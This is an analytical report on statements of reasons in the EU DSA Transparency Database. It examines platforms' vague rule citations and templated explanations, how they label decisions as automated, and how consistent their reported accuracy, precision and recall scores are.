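Platforms enter the contractual ground in a free-text field, so they can name any rule, and a poor list of categories cannot explain vague entries there. TikTok cited harassment and bullying in about a third of its terms-based statements, but in another 26.1% it cited only its "Community Guidelines", which is the entire rulebook. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms every time, which is consistent with many platforms' use of standard sentences. The optional link to the rule was blank in 99.9% of the statements in the sample, although a platform could presumably store one link for each rule and add it automatically.

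The list probably explains much of the catch-all reporting by shops and sites with a lot of adult content, but much less of the vagueness on Facebook and TikTok. Ranucci and colleagues suggest a new mandatory field for the kind of rule, such as harm-based, commercial or procedural, so that platforms would use the harm categories only for harms. They also want clearer boundaries between the sub-categories, which would be the easiest of their proposals to carry out.

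Another option would be to require a keyword whenever a platform chooses the residual category. A platform that removed pornography could then report it as "Adult sexual material" with almost no effort, and if it refused, it would find it hard to blame the list. However, the keywords include their own catch-all, "Not captured by any other keyword".

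## Standard wording in the explanations

A platform that picks a vague category can still explain its decision in its own words. The mandatory field for facts and circumstances holds up to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, which is plenty of room to identify the part of a post that broke a rule and explain why. In the first months of the database, Facebook and Instagram used about 1% of that space.

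### What platforms wrote in 2023

Kaushal and colleagues examined this field in their sample of 131 million statements and found mostly templates. Google Shopping filed the same text in 99.5% of its statements. The text lists the kinds of information Google considers when it reviews products and accounts, such as product data, the quality of the seller's website and past violations. Google did not identify which of these had counted against the product in question, so the text would have been equally accurate for a product it had approved.

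TikTok used the same sentence in 98.5% of its statements: "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations." The form already has a menu in which platforms state whether they acted on a notice or on their own initiative, so the sentence adds no information.

Facebook and Instagram each used only two sentences: "This content was determined to violate terms of use" and the same sentence with "account" in place of "content". The choice between them was somewhat useful because, as *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) points out, the form has no dedicated field for whether the platform acted against an account or a particular item. But neither sentence gives any facts about the account or item.

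The texts ranged from 51 characters on Instagram, the length of either sentence, to 635 on YouTube. Length does not reliably indicate detail, though, since Google Shopping's all-purpose text has 433 characters.

AliExpress was the exception. It told one seller that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product, and another that a product looked enough like a certain logo to confuse consumers. It identified the product by number in both messages. AliExpress filed about 650,000 statements in the ten days of the sample, far too many to write by hand, so these messages probably also came from templates, with blanks for the product and the problem. Standard wording can therefore be specific if the platform fills in the right details.

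Some platforms also wrote precise texts in other fields. When a visibility restriction did not match a menu option, they chose "other" and described it. In 7.9% of these cases, the platform wrote that it would not recommend a live video and would restrict it in search results for 10 minutes. But the field for the facts behind these restrictions held a stock sentence.

### Whether the wording has changed

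Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count of the facts field across all the large platforms. Later evidence covers other text fields or far fewer statements, and it suggests little has changed.

Esser and Spanakis (2025), in *Linking Transparency and Accountability*, collected about 1.2 billion TikTok statements and examined the field where a platform explains why the content breaks its terms. One text about harassment and trolling accounted for more than 36% of the entries, and the ten most common texts accounted for more than 85%. TikTok's wording varies more in this field than in the facts field, but the paper's examples only summarize policy. The explanation TikTok filed for the misinformation video in May 2026 also summarized policy. In the facts field of that statement, TikTok wrote one sentence citing own-initiative investigations, much as it had in 2023.

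Other platforms have the same problem. Groesch and colleagues, cited by Ranucci and colleagues, found that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the minimum category label.

The most recent measurement is Brandes's sample of 25 statements, nearly all from 2 November 2026. Brandes randomly ordered the 396 platforms listed in the database's filter and took one statement from each until there were 25. A language model then graded every free-text field, and Brandes checked the grades. A text counted as generic if the platform could have used it, just as truthfully, for every similar decision it made on the same ground.

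Eighteen of the 25 statements contained no explanation of why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of these restated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule. The other three named a narrower rule but did not specify what in the item had broken it. Brandes had expected most of the statements to include an explanation of how the rule applied.

The remaining seven gave some reason, such as a "Photo Quality Issue" or the presence of another advertising site's logo in a picture. Only one of the 25 passed a stricter reading, which required a statement of fact about the particular item. In that case, the platform had removed a browser extension for requesting two permissions that the extension did not use, and named both.

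Because the sample is small, the true share of platforms filing unexplained decisions could plausibly be from half to almost nine-tenths. But Brandes gave every platform equal weight, from Pinterest to a news site, whereas Google Shopping alone supplied half of the 2023 sample. Generic wording was common in both samples, so it is not limited to a few very large platforms.

### How much a reason tells the reader

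Counting templates shows how repetitive a field is, but not how much a reader learns from it. Shannon entropy, a standard measure from information theory, gives a rough answer. If a platform gives a certain reason in a share *p* of its statements, a reader who sees that reason learns −log₂ *p* bits. Entropy is the average over all the reasons, weighted by how often each occurs:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

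One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reason that the platform always gives provides zero bits, because the reader could have predicted it without reading the statement.

Kaushal and colleagues published the shares of the most common contractual grounds, which are enough to calculate entropy, although they did not calculate it themselves. Facebook cited section 3.2 of its terms every time, so that section's share, *p*, is 1. Since log₂ 1 is 0, the entropy is 0 bits.

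Pinterest gave "Adult content" in 87.4% of its terms-based statements, followed by hateful activities (4.8%), graphic violence (2.7%), self-injury (1.9%) and medical misinformation (1.6%). Treating the remaining 1.6% as a single value gives

H = 0.170 + 0.210 + 0.141 + 0.109 + 0.095 + 0.095 ≈ 0.82 bits.

"Adult content" gives a reader only 0.19 bits of information because it was already the likely answer, while "Medical misinformation" gives almost 6 bits. The table shows the same calculation for the other platforms with published shares. The last column converts each result into the number of equally common reasons that would have the same entropy.

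| Platform | Entropy of the contractual ground | Equivalent number of equally common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0 bits | 1 |
| Pinterest | 0.82 bits | 1.8 |
| Amazon | 1.35 bits | 2.6 |
| Google Shopping | 2.40 bits | 5.3 |
| TikTok | 2.52 bits | 5.7 |

These are minimum values, except for Facebook's, because the remainder may contain several different reasons. The remainder was 10% of the total for Amazon and about 16% for Google Shopping and TikTok.

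A seller or researcher would learn far more from Google Shopping's ground field, which is short and names the rule, than from its facts field, which has room for 800 words. Even if every statement outside the 99.5% that share the same facts text had its own unique text, the entropy of the facts field would be only about 0.14 bits.

Entropy has serious limits as a measure of explanations. It doesn't depend on whether a text is true, so a platform could raise its score by assigning reasons at random. It also doesn't depend on what the text means. TikTok cites its "Community Guidelines" in 26.1% of its terms-based statements, and this adds to its score although it is the least informative reason on its list. Translation can also inflate the score. TikTok filed its grounds in 31 languages, and a single sentence spread evenly over 31 languages would score almost 5 bits if each version counted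 as a different text.

A platform can also score low because its cases are similar. If most of what Pinterest restricts is pornography, then repeating "Adult content" is accurate. This would not justify Facebook's low score, because section 3.2 is its general rule on what people may share and do there. Entropy is most useful for showing that a field contains almost no information, as it does for Facebook's grounds and Google Shopping's facts. A high score would not show that a platform explains its decisions well.

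### When a short sentence is enough

A short, repetitive text may be all the user needs if the rule is simple. Google Shopping's most common ground, "Promotional overlay on image", is four words long, but a seller who knows which image it refers to can find the overlay and remove it. In the sample that Brandes studied, one platform told a host that they could offer short-term stays again by updating their registration information, and a longer explanation would probably not have been more useful.

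This defence works when the rule concerns something that is clearly present or absent and that the user can see. It is weaker for the "Photo Quality Issue", since the photograph might be blurred, too dark or too small. It fails for harassment, where the user needs to know which words the platform objected to and whom it thought they targeted. A reference to the Community Guidelines as a whole does not explain even a simple rule.

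Platforms can also explain a simple rule badly. Esser and Spanakis reproduce TikTok's standard text about age limits, which gives the minimum age for having an account (13) and for livestreaming (18), and the penalty for breaking each limit. TikTok does not say which limit it applied, so the reader has to work it out from the penalty. TikTok could fix this with almost no effort by using a separate text for each limit.

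Esser and Spanakis also had legal research assistants rate 100 TikTok statements on scales from 1 to 4. The statements averaged 3.40 for clarity of language but only 2.20 for detail, meaning how well they explained why the content broke the rule. The assistants had not seen the posts, so the users themselves might have understood more, particularly where the rule was simple. Knowing what was in the post would help less when the decision depended on how the platform had interpreted a joke or an insult.

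### Why platforms use standard wording

The most obvious reason for standard wording is the labor that individually written explanations would require. Google Shopping filed about 6.8 million statements a day in the 2023 sample. At one minute each, writing them would have taken about 14,000 people working eight-hour days. A duty to explain decisions at this scale could not rely on people writing each explanation from scratch.

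However, this explains why platforms use templates, not why the templates contain so little. Google named the specific problem, such as a promotional overlay, in the ground field, so its systems had already identified it. Software could have copied it into the facts field, perhaps with the overlay's location in the picture. Language models might write longer individual explanations cheaply, though these have their own problems.

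Privacy is a better reason for some omissions. A platform can't quote an insulting post in a public record if the quotation would reveal who wrote it, and checking millions of quotations for personal data would be expensive and unreliable. But many details identify nobody, such as the two unused permissions in the browser extension or a wrongly selected brand name. YouTube removed user IDs and product names from some of the explanations it filed for illegal content, so platforms can sometimes remove the identifying part and keep the reason.

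A third worry is that explanations help people evade the rules. In a submission on the DSA published by Ireland's enterprise department, Google asked for transparency measures that would protect privacy and commercially sensitive information and stop bad actors "gaming the system". The concern is reasonable because a fraudster who learns which signal exposed a fake shop will hide it next time. The risk is greater because the European Commission lets anyone search the database's free-text fields.

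A platform can tell a user that a particular sentence broke its harassment rule without disclosing anything about its detection software. A user who then avoids such sentences is complying with the rule, which is presumably what the platform wants. The exemption for bulk commercial spam also covers some of the cases where evasion is the greatest danger.

Legal caution probably matters too, although the evidence is indirect. A general explanation is harder to disprove than one that commits the platform to a specific account of what happened. In one statement that Brandes examined, the platform listed five possible reasons, and its keyword pointed to one of them, that the content was not in German. But the platform had recorded the content's language as German. This contradiction would not have been visible if the platform had written only "violation of our terms". Ranucci and colleagues similarly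 suggest that a broad category may be safer for a platform worried about enforcement.

Companies have also argued for interpreting their obligations narrowly, as CCIA Europe did when it objected to the form's mandatory fields. A company that takes this view has little reason to volunteer more detail.

The law leaves room for standard wording. Ranucci and colleagues note that no benchmark or official guidance defines how much precision is "reasonably possible" under Article 17(4). In practice, platforms decide for themselves how much detail is enough. Kaushal and colleagues thought generic texts might not give users what they need for a well-argued complaint, but left open whether such texts were unlawful.

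Platforms also don't seem to expect a penalty. In September 2024, a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission what it planned to do about platforms' "overly general responses". GFF complained that TikTok typically refers to a law or its own terms in the abstract, and often gives no further detail even when users ask. The DSA's maximum fine is large, but it deters weakly if nobody has established which texts are too vague. TikTok was still using its one-sentence account of the facts more than two and a half years after the database opened.

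Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, studied 353 million statements from eight social media platforms and concluded that the form was partly inadequate for the platforms' reporting needs. This excuses vague categories more than vague texts, because platforms can use free text to make up for an unsuitable menu, as some did when they described restrictions that the menu did not cover.

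Of these explanations, the vague standard and the lack of consequences seem the most important. Cost and privacy limit what a platform can write, but AliExpress faced both and still told sellers what was wrong with their products. It may have had a commercial reason, because a seller who can correct a listing can start selling again. A social network gains less when a user understands why it removed a video. A platform without such an incentive will probably write more than the minimum only if the law clearly requires it.

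### Recovering the rule afterwards

If platforms do not identify the rule they applied, researchers can try to work it out from the text. *LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues, 2024) used language models to retrieve sections of a platform's terms and explain its statements with them. According to Ranucci and colleagues, the paper found that the reasons were typically generic and that most did little more than cite a violation of the terms. Esser and Spanakis point out that their system of several cooperating models can be expensive to run, and that an early mistake can carry through to the final answer.

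Esser and Spanakis compared a wider range of methods on TikTok. They combined five of its policy documents, including the terms of service, the Community Guidelines and the advertising rules, and used GPT-4.1 to divide them into 124 passages. Two legal research assistants from a team of four independently chose the passage or passages that best matched each of the 100 statements.

The assistants often disagreed. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.243, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a statement about gambling, one chose a passage on regulating gambling and related activities, while the other chose TikTok's list of things banned from branded content. Both choices were sensible, and without the video nobody could tell which rule TikTok had applied.

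The best automated method combined keyword matching with an OpenAI model that compares the meanings of texts. It scored 0.784 on mean reciprocal rank, a measure that gives 1 point when the correct passage comes first, half a point when it is second, a third when it is third, and so on. It put a correct passage first for 71% of the statements and in the top five for 89%. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Esser and Spanakis chose the balance between the two techniques by comparing results on the same statements.

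Keyword matching alone put a correct passage first for 58% of the statements. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had to name a single passage, were right 40% and 25% of the time. Both models are well behind the newest ones, so a current model might do much better. "Correct" here means only that the method agreed with the research assistants, who were guessing from the same text.

The tool can help a user who has received a vague explanation and wants a short list of rules to check. It is less useful for establishing whether TikTok's explanation was faithful, because the passage most similar to TikTok's wording may not be the one its moderator or software applied, and no method can recover details that TikTok left out.

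TikTok presumably knows which policy it enforced, since it had to choose a standard text for that policy. It could prevent this guesswork by filling in the optional link to the rule.

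## How many decisions are reported as automated

Platforms must label every statement with how far software was responsible for the decision. They choose the label from a menu, so labels are much easier to count than explanations. By the European Commission's count, platforms labelled 43% of their decisions as fully automated in the 180 days before 2 September 2026. This figure depends heavily on which companies file the most statements and on what each of them means by "partially automated", so it is not a reliable measure of how much moderation machines now do.

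### What the two fields record

Each statement of reasons has two mandatory fields about automation. In the automated detection field, the platform states whether software found the content ("Yes" or "No"). In the automated decision field, it chooses "Fully automated", "Partially automated" or "Not automated".

The answers can combine in any way. If a user reports a post and software removes it without review, the platform should choose "No" and "Fully automated". If software flags a post and a moderator then decides to remove it, the platform should choose "Yes" and "Not automated". Trujillo and colleagues studied eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days and found that only YouTube used all six combinations.

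Article 17(3)(c) of the DSA requires platforms to disclose their use of automated means, and the European Commission added the three-step scale for the degree of automation. The Commission's technical page lists the three values without defining them. Its documentation defines "fully automated", but the definition, which Trujillo and colleagues quote, uses the term "decision-process" without explaining it. "Partially automated" seems to cover everything between the extremes, from a moderator who relied on machine translation to one who took two seconds to confirm the software's output.

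The rules for transparency reports don't settle the matter either. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), platforms report how many measures they took "solely" by automated means and how many they took without automated means, but there is no row for partly automated measures. The instructions also don't clearly separate detection from decision. One column is titled "Number of measures taken after detection with solely automated means", but platforms must fill it with measures they took "solely using automated means". If software detects a post and a person then decides to act on it, the measure fits the title but not the instruction.

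The Commission's July 2025 revision of the database did not change the automation fields. Trujillo and colleagues examined filings from the following six months and called for explicit definitions of solely automated, partially automated and non-automated moderation, because platforms seemed to interpret the terms differently.

### A million copies of one image

Suppose a moderator decides that a photograph breaks a platform's rule on graphic violence. The platform stores a digital fingerprint of the photograph, and its software removes every upload that matches. If the software removes a million copies in a month, the platform files a million statements of reasons.

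Platforms often moderate this way. Papaevangelou and Votta note in *Trading nuance for scale* that platforms find terrorist and copyrighted material mostly by matching, whereas toxic or hateful posts may need both software and human review. The table shows how the platform could label the million removals, depending on what it counts as the decision.

| What counts as the decision | Automated detection | Automated decision | Share fully automated |
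|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each copy | Yes | Fully automated | 100% |
| Judging the photograph and applying that judgment to each copy | Yes or No | Partially automated | 0% |
| Judging the photograph | No | Not automated | 0% |

The last option is hard to defend, since software found and removed every copy. The other two are reasonable. One reason to choose "partially" is that a person looked at the photograph and judged it. Another is that it would be somewhat misleading to give these removals the same label as those by a classifier, a program that predicts whether a new picture is violent.

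The case for "fully" is that nobody looked at the individual posts. One copy might have appeared in a news report and another in a post condemning the violence, and a user who wants to appeal needs to know that no person considered that context. A platform could also stretch the argument for "partially" too far. People write all the rules and choose the examples that classifiers learn from, so if any earlier human contribution counted, no decision would ever be fully automated.

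A workable test would be whether a person considered the particular item before the restriction began. The million removals are fully automated by that test. The Commission could add a separate value for copies of something a person had already reviewed, which would keep the useful part of the other reading.

Outsiders can't tell which reading a platform has adopted because, as Brandes found, they can't re-derive a decision from its record.

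### What the eight social media platforms reported

The table combines figures from both studies by Trujillo and colleagues. It shows how many statements each platform filed in the second half of 2025 (630.27 million in all) and the automation labels it used most often in the first 100 days of the database (25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024).

| Platform | Statements, July–December 2025 | Statements per monthly user | Most common labels in the first 100 days |
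|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.06 million | 0.70 | Automated detection, partially automated decision (99%) |
| TikTok | 169.25 million | 0.95 | Automated detection, fully automated decision (92%) |
| Pinterest | 169.07 million | 2.00 | No automated detection, partially automated decision (98%) |
| Instagram | 53.17 million | 0.18 | Automated detection, partially automated decision (93%) |
| YouTube | 51.88 million | 0.11 | Automated detection, decision not automated (51%) |
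| Snapchat | 2.45 million | 0.03 | No automation (74%) |
| X | 0.22 million | 0.003 | No automation (100%) |
| LinkedIn | 0.18 million | 0.003 | Automated detection, decision not automated (64%) |

Two years later, the largest filers' labels had hardly changed. In the second half of 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Pinterest reported non-automated detection and a partially automated decision in 99% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram labelled no decisions as fully automated, and X labelled almost everything as manual. Moderation software improved greatly in those two years, so the lack of change suggests that each company decided early how to interpret the form and kept to that interpretation.

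Pinterest's labels are puzzling because it is hard to see how people could have found 167 million items in six months without software. One possible explanation is that Pinterest's users often save the same pictures, so staff may have judged a picture once and software then removed every saved copy. Pinterest might well describe that detection as human and the decision as partially automated. The median gap between posting and restriction was 372 days, as one would expect if software were clearing out old copies. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for why Pinterest's transparency report describes its moderation as highly automated.

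Trujillo and colleagues also find it odd that Pinterest's statements per user rose from about 0.5 in the early data to 2. Much of the rise occurred because the later period was 184 days long instead of 100, and Pinterest's reported user count fell from 124 million to 85 million. Statements per day rose by only about half.

X's filings are harder to believe. X reported that it took practically all these decisions without automation and on the day the user posted the content, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. People would have had to notice, report and review nearly all of these posts before midnight. X might be entering the same date for the post and the decision, in which case the reported speed is wrong but the "not automated" label could still be right. But Papaevangelou and Votta also judged X's data unreliable, because X acknowledges in its transparency reports that it uses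 automated tools.

A platform that automates 91% of its decisions, as TikTok reported, may still need many moderators. The other 9% of TikTok's decisions came to about 15 million in six months, six times as many as Snapchat filed in total. According to *Trading nuance for scale*, TikTok listed 5,827 moderators in its 2023 transparency reports and Facebook listed 1,362, though the comparison is rough because the companies count moderators differently.

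### Whether automated decisions are faster

Papaevangelou and Votta examined 439 million statements from the same eight platforms in the database's first four months and found a strong correlation between automation and speed. For each country or group of countries, they compared the share of content that software had detected with the median number of days between posting and restriction. They could do this only for TikTok and YouTube, because most platforms applied nearly all their decisions across all of Europe and X reported a delay of zero.

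The link between human involvement and longer delays is clearest in TikTok's restrictions in France, where people detected more of the content and tended to make the decisions, and the median delay was over 30 days. YouTube's delays sometimes exceeded 100 days even when software had detected the content, and they were much longer with manual review.

This doesn't show that automating a decision makes it faster. More than 99% of the statements applied throughout the EU or the wider European Economic Area, so restrictions in a single country are unusual. Many of them probably depend on national law, and legal questions take longer to resolve than moderation questions, whether or not software is involved. Platforms are also most likely to automate the easy cases.

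The delay also includes the time before anyone noticed the content. If a post goes unreported for a month and a moderator then removes it within a minute, the delay is a month. Software that scans uploads has an advantage on this measure because it finds posts sooner.

The link between automation and speed looks even weaker across whole platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the first 100 days, TikTok applied 89% of its restrictions on the day of posting, which fits the theory. But Snapchat, which reported no automation in 74% of its statements, applied 81.4% of its restrictions within a week of posting. YouTube's software detected at least 79% of the content it restricted, yet 70.7% of its restrictions came more than 30 days after posting.

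### How one company can change the overall rate

The overall share of fully automated decisions is an average in which each platform counts in proportion to the number of statements it files:

R = Σ *s* × *a*

For each platform, *s* is its share of all statements and *a* is the share of its own decisions that it labels fully automated. R can therefore change because a platform automates more, files more statements, or relabels what it was already doing.

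Trujillo and colleagues do not publish R for the second half of 2025, but a reader can estimate it from their figures. The calculations below are not theirs. TikTok filed 169.25 million of the 630.27 million statements, or 26.9%, and labelled 91% of them as fully automated:

0.269 × 0.91 ≈ 0.24

TikTok's fully automated decisions therefore make up about 24% of all decisions. Facebook and Instagram add nothing to that share, and Pinterest and X add almost nothing. Even if YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn had labelled every decision as fully automated, the share would have reached only about 33%.

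The next table shows how the 24% would change if platforms relabelled their decisions without changing how they moderate. The row for Facebook and Instagram assumes that they still label 99% and 93% of their decisions as partially automated, as they did in 2023.

| Change in labelling | Fully automated share, leaving out YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Pinterest's "partially" becomes "fully" | 51% |
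| Facebook's and Instagram's "partially" also becomes "fully" | 88% |
| Only TikTok changes, from "fully" to "partially" | Close to 0% |

All of these totals could be honest under some reading of the form. Pinterest's choice of word alone is worth about 27 percentage points.

The mix of companies matters as much. In the first 100 days, TikTok filed 52% of the eight platforms' statements and labelled 92% of its own as fully automated, so its fully automated statements made up 48% of the total. By the second half of 2025, that share had halved to 24%. TikTok's own rate of automation had barely changed, but it was filing half as many statements per day (0.92 million, down from 1.85 million) while Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest were filing more. The totals alone are therefore not evidence that social media moved back toward human moderators.

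Trujillo and colleagues found that, across the eight platforms in the early data, those that automated more of their decisions also tended to file more statements per user (a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is perfect). With only eight platforms, this is weak evidence, but if the pattern holds more widely, an average over statements makes the typical platform look more automated than it is.

These problems have affected research too. Trujillo and colleagues criticised an earlier study by Drolsbach and Pröllochs for pooling all the platforms in a regression on automation when TikTok supplied more than 60% of the data. The study also merged the different levels of automation.

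Papaevangelou and Votta conclude that platforms enforce "the vast majority" of decisions automatically. TikTok filed 54% of the statements in their sample. If the platforms used each label in the same proportions as in the first 100 days, only about half of the decisions in the sample were fully automated. The conclusion would then hold only if partially automated decisions count as automatic.

Outside social media, Google Shopping has even more influence on the overall rate. It accounted for 52.2% of the decisions in the November 2023 sample that Kaushal and colleagues studied, so the share reported as fully automated would have been at least 52% if Google Shopping had labelled all its decisions that way, and at most 48% if it had labelled none. Over the first 100 days, it accounted for 67.8% of nearly 1.5 billion statements, which changes those limits to 68% and 32%.

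### What a reader can infer from the 43%

Platforms reported that software alone made about 1.6 billion of the 3.8 billion decisions they filed in those 180 days. The other 2.2 billion include every decision labelled "partially automated". The front page gives no separate figure for those, so it doesn't show how many decisions people made without automation.

Most of the 1.6 billion probably did not come from social media. If the eight platforms filed about as many statements in 2026 as in the second half of 2025, they supplied roughly a sixth of the total and about a tenth of the fully automated ones. The rest came mainly from marketplaces and other services. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a blog post about a recount of the Commission's data, warns that almost any sum across platforms "is really just measuring Google Shopping".

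If Google Shopping still accounted for 67.8% of all statements, it must have labelled between about 16% and 63% of its decisions as fully automated for the overall figure to be 43%. The low end assumes that the other platforms labelled all their decisions as fully automated, and the high end assumes that they labelled none that way.

"Automated" also covers more than artificial intelligence. A platform reports a decision as automated whether a large language model analyzed the meaning of a post or a simple script found that a product listing had no price. The 43% therefore doesn't measure how much moderation AI systems do. It also doesn't measure how often the software was right, which platforms report separately.

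The share of decisions that no person considered individually is probably higher than 43%. A platform has little reason to choose "fully automated" if someone reviewed the item, but "partially automated" is a safe choice because it is hard to disprove. Facebook and Instagram never use the "fully automated" label in the database, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. How much higher the share is depends on how often a person individually considers the decisions labeled "partially automated".

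Changes in how much moderation is automated are best tracked one platform at a time. The European Commission lets visitors filter its dashboard by platform and plans to keep five years of totals there. A sudden jump in one company's rate would still need checking, because a change in how the company interprets "partially" automated could produce the same jump as new software.

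## How accurate platforms say their automated moderation is

The automation labels show whether software made a decision, but not whether the decision was right. The common template for transparency reports includes three scores that measure this: accuracy, precision and recall. In the first reports to use the template, which cover the second half of 2025, most of the large social media platforms' scores were above 90%. The scores are hard to compare, though, because the platforms apparently calculated them for very different sets of content.

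### Three ways to count mistakes

Suppose that users upload 10,000 posts, that 100 of them break the rules, and that software decides which to remove.

| | Post breaks the rules | Post follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software removes it | 60 | 20 |
| Software leaves it up | 40 | 9,880 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts that the software handled correctly. Of the 10,000 posts here, it correctly removed 60 and correctly left up 9,880, so its accuracy is 99.4%. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, which is 60 of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed, which is 60 of 100, or 60%.

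Accuracy is the least useful of the three measures when violations are rare. In this example, software that removed nothing would be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 posts were harmless. Precision and recall avoid this problem because neither counts harmless posts that were left up.

Precision and recall also correspond to two harms the DSA is meant to limit. People lose lawful posts or listings for no good reason when precision is low, and threats and scams stay online when recall is low. A platform can usually improve one score by worsening the other if it changes how confident the software must be before removing something, so a reader needs both. The DSA requires only "accuracy" and does not define it. The Commission added precision and recall in the template.

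### What the platforms reported

The first three columns of scores are the overall values Trujillo and colleagues collected from the reports. The last column, which is not theirs, shows what share of the content must have broken the rules if a platform's three scores all describe the same set of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
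| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | 145% |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |

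YouTube's two recall scores are the strangest. Taken literally, they mean that its software caught 15 of every 10,000 rule-breaking items from users, but 9,996 of every 10,000 rule-breaking advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues say the gap raises questions about how to interpret the scores. Facebook's recall of 0.52 is more plausible, and means that its software missed almost half of the violations.

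Facebook must have rounded its accuracy up to 1 from at least 0.995, because software that misses violations can't be perfectly accurate. This rounding is why the table gives only an upper limit for Facebook and Instagram. Rounding also makes the results for LinkedIn and Pinterest imprecise. LinkedIn's could be between about 3% and 10%.

### Deriving the implied share

Let *v* be the share of items that break the rules. The software removes a share R of these, so correct removals make up R*v* of all items and misses make up (1 − R)*v*. For each correct removal there are (1/P − 1) wrong ones, so wrong removals make up R*v*(1/P − 1) of all items. Misses and wrong removals are the only possible mistakes, and together they must equal 1 − A:

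1 − A = (1 − R)*v* + R*v*(1/P − 1)

Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

In the example with 10,000 posts, this is 0.006 / 0.6, or 1%, as it should be. For YouTube's user content, the result is similar:

*v* = 0.0108 / (1 − 0.0030 + 0.0017) ≈ 0.011

Out of a million items, about 10,800 would break the rules. The software would remove 16 of those and about three harmless items. If YouTube had switched the software off, accuracy would still have been 98.92%, which matches the reported score to four digits.

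TikTok's scores imply the opposite kind of content:

*v* = 0.082 / (1 − 1.876 + 0.961) ≈ 0.96

These scores can't cover everything people upload to TikTok. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last three months of 2025, or about 0.5% of uploads.

Snapchat's scores are impossible for any single set of items:

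*v* = 0.16 / (1 − 1.900 + 1.0106) ≈ 1.45

Snapchat's reported accuracy of 84% is too low to be consistent with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.94. For every 100 items that break the rules, that recall means five misses, and that precision means about six wrong removals. That is 11 mistakes among at least 106 items, so accuracy must be at least about 90%. Rounding does not explain the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded values would require about 128% of all items to break the rules.

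Snap replaced its 27 February report with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026), dated 1 April, so the impossible combination may come from figures the company has since corrected.

### Why the scores don't fit together

The most likely reason the platforms differ so much is that some measured their software on all content and others only on content that had already been flagged. The implied shares for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube's user content are around 1% or less, which is plausible for a whole platform. Meta removed less than 1% of what people produced on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The shares for X, Pinterest and YouTube's advertisements are 59% to 75%, as one would expect for flagged content.

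A platform's choice of which content to count can greatly change its reported accuracy. Suppose TikTok calculated accuracy for all uploads and removed 0.5% of them, with the same precision and recall. Its accuracy would rise from 91.8% to about 99.96% without any improvement in the software.

TikTok may also have used an unusual definition of recall. According to Global Dating Insights, a trade news site that summarised TikTok's report, the company's systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those decisions. The same two figures appear in the table as recall and precision. But TikTok can only count the violations it knows about. If "all violating content" means everything that its software or staff eventually removed, then 93.8% is the share that software handled alone, and harmful material that both missed is left out of the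 calculation.

A similar choice might explain YouTube's recall for user content. If YouTube counted only fully automated removals, a video that software found and a moderator removed would count as a miss. This is a guess, and the report may instead contain an error.

Averaging correct scores can produce an impossible combination. For example, a platform might use one classifier for 90% of its items, with an accuracy of 0.80, a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85, and another that handles the remaining 10% perfectly. Accuracy over all items is then 0.82. If the platform reports this alongside simple averages of the two classifiers' precision (0.95) and recall (0.925), the three scores together imply that 146% of the content broke the rules, almost the same percentage as for Snapchat.

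The platforms also need some way of deciding which removals were mistakes. In its *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023), TikTok called the outcomes of user appeals the relevant measure of its automated tools. Appeals can reveal only wrong removals that someone contests, so they provide no estimate of recall. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company instead estimates precision from samples of the content it acted on. Sampling should find mistakes that nobody appealed, but the result depends on who checks the sample and how.

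Meta's precision scores differ considerably between its reports. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision worldwide at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Its EU reports for the previous six months give 96% and 97%. The figures do not contradict each other, because the worldwide measure covers human reviewers as well as software. But a reader who saw only the EU figures would infer an error rate for removals less than half the worldwide one.

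Accuracy checks will become harder to interpret if AI systems do more of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was starting to use AI to measure how common violating content is. A capable model may well apply the rules more consistently than a tired reviewer. However, if it misses the same violations as the moderation software, recall will look higher than it is.

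### What the instructions require

The European Commission's instructions for the template leave most of these choices to the platforms. The instructions give no formula for the scores and do not specify which content to measure them on. Platforms must report the three scores separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and may add separate rows for text, images, audio and video. They must also justify their choice of indicators.

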